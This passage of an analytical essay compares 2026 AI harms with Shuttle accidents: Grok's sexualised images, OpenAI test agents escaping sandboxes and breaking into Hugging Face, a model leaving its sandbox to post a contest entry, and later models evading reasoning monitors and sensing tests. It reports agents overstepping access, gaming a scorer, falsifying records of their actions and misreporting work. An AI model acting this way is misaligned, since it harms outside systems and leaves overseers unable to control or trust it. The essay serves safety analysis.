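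### Restrictions that came in steps

By 3 January, Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). The account normally posts what the chatbot generates, so the post is weak evidence of what the company knew. X announced its first restriction five days later.

| Date | Restriction | What remained possible |
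|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2026 | X limited Grok's image creation to paying users | Paying users could continue, and the separate Grok app and website were unaffected |
| 14 January | X blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and blocked newly generated images of this kind where they were illegal | The app and website still made sexual images in private |
| Reported on 14 October | xAI stopped users in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content in the separate chatbot | The change applied to Britain |

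The details of the January changes come from Conger and colleagues, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The details of the October change come from *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*, Reuters found in February, between the second and third steps, that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented.

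During those nine days of delay, Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, according to a New York Times estimate. High engagement gave X a reason to wait. Its head of product announced on 6 January that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. OpenAI had a similar reason to keep its flattering ChatGPT update, but it began to withdraw the update within days.

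The restrictions sharply reduced the number of new images on X, but they did not remove the old ones. Particle.news reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate could still find 29 percent of the sexualised images of minors in its sample after the changes. Deleting a post also leaves any copies that other people have saved. OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o and stop the worst of the flattery for everyone, but a woman whose altered photograph had spread across X gained almost nothing from a safer version of Grok. Like a developer who has released open weights, she could not recall the copies on other people's computers.

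The remaining use of Grok was also harder to study. The chatbot's account on X had posted its images publicly, while people who used the separate app could keep theirs private. A fall in the number of images on X therefore does not show an equal fall in the number made. Marsh adds in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images made without consent.

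### Who is responsible for the images

The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, who sued on 23 November 2026, argue that Grok worked much as its makers intended. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Virginia's claim that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", and xAI did promote a "spicy mode". The Shuttle investigators dealt with people who ignored warnings that a machine was not behaving as designed. If the states are right, the Grok images followed from the design and did not surprise the designers, so better detection of anomalies would not have helped.

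xAI blames its users, saying that child sexual abuse material has no place on X or in Grok and that people who try to make it "should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law". *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company sued a South Carolina man over such images, the first case of its kind, while other plaintiffs were suing the company for making them possible. The company has also told a British court, in a suit brought by the MP Jess Asato, that obviously fictitious AI images cannot breach a person's privacy.

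Although users wrote the instructions, and some of them committed crimes, a company that expects misuse can prepare for it, as the other makers of image generators had to some extent. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. NASA's safety offices were also thinly staffed.

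The EU's Digital Services Act already required X, as one of the largest online platforms, to assess and reduce such risks. X had published three annual reports under this law, and none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it was either part of X or a closely related system. X's omission kept a risk out of official reports, much as NASA's 1983 reporting rule had.

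On 26 January the European Commission began to investigate whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks. The investigation covers whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before adding the features (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had still not reached a decision on 3 December.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened its own case on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert, it concluded three weeks later that it had no jurisdiction over xAI, so the case covers only X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content in October, after X fixed a separate weakness in its age checks. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever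 is greater, and in serious cases it can ask a court to block the service.

The clearest legal response has been an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that removing content "after the harm is done" was "not nearly enough", as Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports. She was rejecting the idea that a company can release a product first and correct it later, at least for this kind of harm. Vergnolle wonders whether the EU would have done better to enforce the law it already had.

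### Compared with the loss of a crew

The Shuttle's astronauts volunteered for a job they knew was dangerous. It is doubtful how well they understood the danger, since NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about it by a factor of a thousand. ChatGPT's users choose to open the app, but a teenager who wants help with homework hardly agrees to a risk that nobody has measured. The women in Grok's images did not agree to be involved at all. Their nearest equivalent in the Shuttle program is the people under its flight path, and the debris injured none of them when Columbia broke up over Texas.

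A Shuttle accident was also impossible to miss. If one in 500 of the 8,000 people in the invented example died, the 16 deaths would outnumber those in both Shuttle accidents together, but they would occur in different towns over many weeks, and each family might think its case was unique. So far, lawyers and journalists have made many of the connections between such cases. Everyone could see the Grok images, but no single image marked the moment when misuse of the feature became a disaster.

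After Challenger, a single commission investigated the whole accident and reported within five months. The investigation of Grok is divided among several authorities. The European Commission is examining X's risk assessments, Ofcom the illegal content on X, and the two American states whether the companies misled consumers. None of these cases is mainly about why Grok's developers released the feature as it was. They move more slowly than the Challenger commission did, partly because they can end in fines, which gives the company a right to answer the evidence. For deaths linked to ChatGPT, families have mostly had to bring the evidence to court themselves.

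The loss of an orbiter stopped Shuttle flights at once, so NASA did not need to decide beforehand how many deaths would be too many. When harm builds up slowly, no single event forces a halt, and somebody has to choose a limit in advance. For a chatbot, as for a medicine, the limit could be a certain rise in crises among users of the new version compared with people still using the old one. OpenAI published its October 2025 figures without stating a level at which it would withdraw a model.

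Grok needed a simpler rule, because sexual images of children have no benefit to weigh against the harm. X could have promised beforehand to switch off image editing after the first confirmed sexual image of a child. News organisations were reporting such images by 3 January. If X had confirmed one and switched off the feature that day, it would have prevented about a million sexualised images of women by 8 January, at the average rate in the New York Times estimate. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned the chatbot, and some national bans ended after the company added safeguards, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026).

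## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, harm from models still under test

The harms described so far began after a company had released a product or published a model's weights. The Shuttle lesson, not to end testing too early, also concerns the moment of release. It rests on the assumption that a machine still in testing endangers few people except those who work on it. That is fair for a booster clamped to a test stand, but an AI agent under test works on a computer, and if that computer has any route to the internet, the agent may be able to act on strangers' machines.

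In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the attack and did not plan to. Nobody had declared that model ready for any use, so a rule against declaring models ready too early would not have protected Hugging Face.

### A test with the safeguards switched off

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that block such work in its products. It relied on sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

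If the sandboxes failed, the test would be more dangerous than ordinary use. OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when run with the instructions and software of its public products.

Two models took part in the break-in, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with its safeguards on. The three investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote out before acting.

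Some of the tasks were impossible because ExploitGym's developers had accidentally included weaknesses that nobody can exploit. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent, while the developers put the impossible share at 30 to 40 percent. If the developers are right, models must have reached some of the answers OpenAI counted as correct by an unintended route. Its scorer checked only whether the agent had the right flag, not how the agent got it.

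From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. But their sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages there. By 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They also got onto the internet through weaknesses in the same service.

On 10 July one agent found access credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them. The next morning it found a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal data, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. They ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, took credentials and some private data, and copied four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

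The agents could have passed the test without any of this. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended weakness, which it did not do. Most of them hoped to find details of the scorer at Hugging Face that would help them get past the check they expected. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

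### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later it announced an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It deciphered most of the disguised material with open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, which supports the argument that such models help defenders.

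OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | In training, an agent used a message board and some agents reached the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no halt |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service crashed under the agents' traffic, and staff found that an intruder had administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
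| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response. The June decision resembles NASA's handling of the first eroded O-rings, since staff saw unintended behaviour and let the run continue. Information also failed to travel upwards, as happened at NASA after the 1983 change in reporting rules. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know how important it was.

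OpenAI did more in early July than NASA had done about its O-rings. It took the service offline, closed the route the agents had used, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. But it had not fixed the agents' behaviour, and less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again by another route.

Agents were also attacking OpenAI itself by 19 July. In the hours between that day's first alert and the halt, they read 956 passwords and other secrets that OpenAI had stored for its research systems. OpenAI now wants staff to receive a warning within 30 minutes after its monitors detect serious misbehaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which is where the Thiokol engineer Boisjoly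 thought it belonged before the Challenger launch. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it judged the system against an incident whose details it already knew.

### Many copies with one flaw

AI developers run thousands of copies of one model, and all of them can share a mistake, as the Shuttle's four primary computers could. If failures were instead independent, and each of 1,000 copies had a 1 percent chance of failing, about 10 would fail. More than 20 would fail in fewer than one in 500 trials.

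Now suppose the copies share one flaw, which has a 1 percent chance of appearing in any trial and makes all 1,000 fail when it does. The average is still 10 failures per trial, but a developer that has prepared for 20 will be overwhelmed when the flaw appears. This is why engineers treat common-cause failure separately from ordinary breakdowns.

A shared flaw also makes a large test less informative. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of failing and failures are independent, all 1,000 copies will pass only about once in 23,000 trials, so a clean result is strong evidence that the true failure rate is below 1 percent. If the copies share a flaw that makes them all fail together 1 percent of the time, all 1,000 will pass in 99 trials out of 100. The developer then learns no more from testing 1,000 copies under the same conditions than from testing one.

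The ExploitGym agents shared a flaw that seems to have come from training, the effects of which were present in every copy of the finished model. OpenAI reviewed the internal model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around a task. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. Such behaviour became more common as training went on, and agents shared information through improvised channels in increasingly serious ways. OpenAI had made a similar mistake when it trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. In both cases, the score measured something other than what the company wanted.

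Shared flaws often need a trigger. In the 1981 rehearsal, the Shuttle's computers froze only because a second engine failed within a particular half-second after the first. For the agents, the main trigger was an impossible task. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join. A shorter test with solvable tasks might have shown almost none of this behaviour.

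Most of the agents never used the board. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used it were 6 percent. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part in it. The simple model of a shared flaw therefore fits that group well but the test as a whole badly.

Copies of a model also don't behave identically, because chance affects the words they produce. One agent concluded that another was doing something malicious and stayed out of the attack. The Shuttle's rule of excluding any computer that disagreed with the others would have excluded the one agent that behaved properly.

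### Copies that help one another

The calculation also assumes that copies fail either separately or together, and that none of them makes another more dangerous. The message board made the second assumption false. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering how to break into a system. If they work alone, on average one will get in. If they share what they learn, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will make the discovery, and then all 1,000 can use it. The expected number of intruders rises to about 630, even though each agent's own chance of making the discovery is the same.

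Only about 20 percent of the agents on the board were involved with Hugging Face until 11 July, when one of them showed that the company's servers could be made to reveal internal files. Another agent repeated the trick and posted instructions, and hundreds joined the attack. That afternoon a third agent ran commands on a server, then began assigning specific jobs to others.

Wijk and colleagues found considerable organisation among the agents. One agent, which had taken over the notes of an earlier copy with the same task, issued about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents agreed on who could change shared tools and let others veto risky steps. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn. When one agent hesitated to run an experiment that would ruin its own task, another pressed it to go ahead because the result would help hundreds.

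The agents showed restraint inconsistently. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as improper contact with an outsider, even though the group was using stolen credentials. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued it anyway. In their search, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of those did.

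A different model used as a backup may offer less protection than the Shuttle's separately written backup program did. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 10 percent of the transcripts from the board but about 5 percent of the attackers, so it may have been less likely to join the attack. Still, one of its copies reproduced the attack on Hugging Face's servers, and others used credentials that the internal model's copies had shared. Both models came from the same company and could read the same instructions.

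OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The history of the boards makes it look less rare. Agents created one in May. After OpenAI wiped the package service in July, they created two more within about five hours of each other, and the agent that created the later one had no information about the earlier one. When something happens repeatedly under similar conditions, a developer should expect it again unless the conditions change.

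The evidence has its own weaknesses. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigators could cover, and it could remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say the removals left their important conclusions intact. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of it. They warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too kindly. Unlike the recovered O-rings that Shuttle engineers measured, the agents could also tamper with the evidence, and in about 7 percent of the transcripts they had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small experiments meant to fool the scorer, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

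A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that serious AI incidents need investigators with the access and independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. The comparison is reasonable, since the Rogers Commission had about four months to study Challenger and NASA did not set its questions. Still, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data each time, and much of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from that work. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and feared there might not be another.

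### An entry in a public contest

An unreleased OpenAI model had also acted outside the company before the July attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which could work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside OpenAI, the model attempted the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

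The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions told entrants to submit publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the entry. Earlier models had given up at that stage.

OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already read it. Six successive record entries cite it, and together they cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. An idea from an unreleased OpenAI model had therefore reached a rival's model through a public website. This did little harm, and the contest benefited. But if the post had contained private data, other entrants would have read that too before OpenAI closed it.

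After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it, because a series of steps can add up to something forbidden even if each one looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

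OpenAI sees the episode as support for iterative deployment. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a new model will do, so a developer should start with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause. Its experience partly supports this, since the model's persistence was new and use by a small group revealed the problem before it could harm more people.

But OpenAI also admits that its existing tests missed the behaviour. It learned of the failure because the model had already got out, and it was fortunate that the result was a contest entry. Limiting the number of users does not limit what a model can reach. If a chatbot is first released to 1,000 people, roughly 1,000 at most can receive a bad answer. But a single agent that can reach the internet can affect people who have never heard of the test, so the safety of limited use depends on the sandbox.

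OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It said it had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That claim concerned one model in internal use, and OpenAI has not said whether the same model drove the attack. OpenAI had mainly monitored models' written reasoning in employees' coding work and had not yet extended that monitoring to all its training and tests. It ran ExploitGym without the protection it had learned to apply to long-running models elsewhere in the company.

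### Other systems the agents reached

OpenAI's agents also used outside computers and accounts that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face.

| When | What the agents reached | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May, during training | Hugging Face users' accounts, through credentials already exposed online; agents created a dataset and small web applications | OpenAI found no link to the July attack; in July it sharply reduced its research systems' access to the web |
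| From 9 July | A computing environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company; agents used it as a base for the attack | Hugging Face contacted Modal to have the agents locked out; Modal said its own platform was not compromised |
| 9–13 July | A user's account with a storage company that OpenAI does not name; agents kept data and tools there | OpenAI preserved the files as evidence and removed the public copies |

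Such behaviour is not confined to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards in other incidents.

OpenAI later isolated high-risk work in stricter sandboxes, with separate network controls around them, and barred it from the open internet. It also plans to give staff a way to stop all tests of a given kind at once. These measures guard against the harm a test can do to outsiders, as a laboratory that handles dangerous germs has to protect its neighbours even if it never sells a vaccine.

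The companies could reverse much of the damage to their computers. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled the 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and rebuilt the affected systems. JFrog could repair its software, which also protects other companies that use it. But stopping the original agents was not enough, because they had left some signing keys and tools in the package service. On 19 July, copies of a different OpenAI model found the keys and tools and regained administrator access.

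Stolen information was harder to recover. Much of it went to OpenAI's own computers, where a cooperative company could delete it, an option victims of data theft rarely have. Some also passed through public pages on Hugging Face, partly in encrypted form, and no one can recover any copies that strangers made there. The stolen files included private test datasets, which their owners may have to treat as compromised because a test loses value once a model has had access to the answers.

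Unlike Microsoft with WizardLM-2, OpenAI held the only copies of the model that had led the attack, so it could withdraw them all. Finding them still took time. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with that family of models. OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, and on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running.

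## GPT-6 Astra, graded access in place of a single declaration

On 7 August 2026, less than a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI warned that another unreleased model, Astra, might be better at hacking. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks later. Only some customers got the model at first, and only a small group got its strongest hacking functions.

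NASA gave the whole Shuttle a single status on one day. OpenAI published a danger rating, a safety judgement, a schedule of who would get access and a launch slogan, and it isn't obvious which of these corresponds to Reagan's declaration.

### What release labels promise

AI companies took their release labels from the software industry. A research preview is an early version that a developer releases to see how people use it. A beta is closer to finished, but users should expect faults. General availability means any customer can use the product and the developer will support it. No common standard defines these terms, so each developer decides what each label commits the developer to.

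A product released under a cautious label can still gain many users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. OpenAI commits to somewhat more when it makes a model generally available, because it promises six months' notice before retiring it. But that is a promise about supply, and OpenAI can make it while still studying how the model behaves.

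The closest match to the 1982 declaration is a sentence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, which says OpenAI believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Like operational status, this is an official claim that a system has had enough testing for general use. The launch slogan two days later, quoted in the headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), sounded more like Reagan, but it did not change what anyone at OpenAI had to do. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

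Reagan vouched for the vehicle, whereas OpenAI vouched for the safeguards around a model it had just rated more dangerous than any before it. NASA also used operational status to justify fewer safety reports, while a Critical rating obliges OpenAI to add protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, the company must also do so during development, whether or not it plans a release.

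That last rule addresses the kind of danger that reached Hugging Face, but it depends on the rating being right. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High because, in tests, the model could not complete an attack on a well-protected target on its own. Copies of Sol then took part in the Hugging Face break-in, although another model did most of the work.

### Four weeks from warning to release

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

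OpenAI had already stopped some work because of Hugging Face, and it stopped more because of its doubts about Astra. It described most of these pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026).

| What OpenAI paused | When | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Straight after the Hugging Face incident | Case by case, some under new controls |
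| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | After OpenAI had strengthened its research systems and widened its monitoring |
| Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August | As each job met the rules; many had not by 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | After new safety and security requirements took effect |

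OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it checked. In this respect OpenAI did better than NASA, which kept flying while O-ring damage grew. But OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and also judged when it had met them.

OpenAI had strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public since June in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Astra did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a trial led by human experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened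 a file.

The evidence that OpenAI could contain these abilities is harder to interpret. OpenAI tested both models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests for cyberattack help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI also uses filters, account checks and a team that looks for abuse afterwards.

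OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack outsiders unprompted. It gave Astra and Sol the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, and placed tempting targets nearby. Sol attacked the targets in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. How reassuring this is depends partly on the number of tests. If there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. The test also copied an incident that OpenAI had just spent weeks trying to keep from recurring.

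Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed one of these simulated attacks in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In OpenAI's test, by contrast, Astra behaved better than Sol. Press reports of the institute's result appeared more than three weeks after the rollout began, though OpenAI may have seen the result earlier.

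One of the safeguards had also become weaker. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls this text better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI added that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI disclosed the problem on release day, so it was more open than NASA had been about the first O-ring erosion, but it still released a model that it was less able to monitor.

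### Who got which functions

The rollout began on 3 September. The Next Web (2026) describes its stages, and OpenAI's statements set out the limits on each group.

| Who | What they could do with Astra |
|---|---|
| A small group of testers | Advanced cybersecurity work, from the start |
| Organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work | Use the general model first, with access to advanced functions expanding later |
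| ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, and outside developers | Use the general model within days, with stricter refusals and filters on cyber requests |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | Use the general model, which refuses a wider range of requests |
| OpenAI's own staff | Use it internally under monitoring, after it has passed tests of its behaviour |

On 5 November OpenAI added a separate model for finding and fixing security flaws, which it offers to trusted defenders through Daybreak (OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*).

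OpenAI made each of these decisions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Management makes the final decision, and OpenAI's board can reverse it. NASA debated the Challenger launch without its safety staff, whereas OpenAI's procedure at least requires a recommendation from a safety group. However, the group's members work for the company that wants to sell the model.

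The limits also have a technical weakness. Ordinary customers get a version of Astra that can still attack computers, and only refusals and filters keep them from using it as the trusted testers can, so the limits are only as secure as those safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards can also block honest work, including tasks unrelated to security. If OpenAI loosens them to satisfy the customers affected, it weakens the limits for everyone.

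NASA could also have graded access to the Shuttle by risk in 1982, limiting flights to professional astronauts and to missions that needed a crew. The Shuttle's operational status made this look unnecessary. NASA invited a schoolteacher aboard Challenger, and the government moved commercial satellites to other rockets only after the accident.

### GPT-6.1 held back, GPT-6.2 released

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. The problem came partly from an attempt to fix "lazy" models, which developers complain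 give up on difficult work. A model trained to persist may also persist past the point where it should ask.

This decision is the best evidence that a company's own checks can overcome commercial pressure. OpenAI gave up a new flagship the day before its developer conference, where it usually presents new products. When NASA faced a public event of that kind in the 1980s, it nearly always tried to keep to its schedule.

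The company had just had another escape. On 20 September a different research model, which was supposed to be training offline, exploited a mistake in the network settings and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitor worked as intended and raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, far longer than OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dealing with such an alarm.

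OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use with its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart only on 23 October. In the meantime, it had its own agents look for ways out of its research systems. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had kept a few internet connections for purposes such as logging, and the agents found flaws in almost every service that used them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

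OpenAI had looked for more anomalies after finding one and had changed its models' training conditions, but its next release is less reassuring.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Both are rated Critical in cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an updated test on browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts, up from 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits, and accepts that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for self-improvement, the ability to help develop better AI. The company built a central system, Control Room, that monitors its models' work and can stop their tasks.

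According to the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model, both GPT-6.2 models leave known obstacles out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra does. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because it misreported its own work. GPT-6.2 may still be far better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, and omitting an obstacle is usually less serious than taking an unauthorised action. But Jain described the standard without putting a number on it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or a lower one.

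The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more worried about monitoring. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It also shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested, so a good score may mean only that it behaves well when observed. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore hide a decline. His argument depends partly on where he expects the trend to lead, but OpenAI's reports document the trend itself. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra is harder still in some respects. If OpenAI compares each model only with the last, it can accept a small decline every time, as NASA did with O-ring erosion.

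The commercial setting had also changed since September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's shares went on sale, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't prove that competition set the date. The public record and a formal inquiry revealed NASA's 1982 motives, but nobody has yet examined OpenAI's that way.

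On 23 November OpenAI began adding a version of GPT-6.2 to ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where it can help people with tasks such as comparing hotels. Paying customers got it first, and OpenAI has given no date for free users, according to Interia's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. OpenAI also rates this version Critical in cybersecurity, a rating it first gave a model 12 weeks earlier, after weeks of pauses.

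### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

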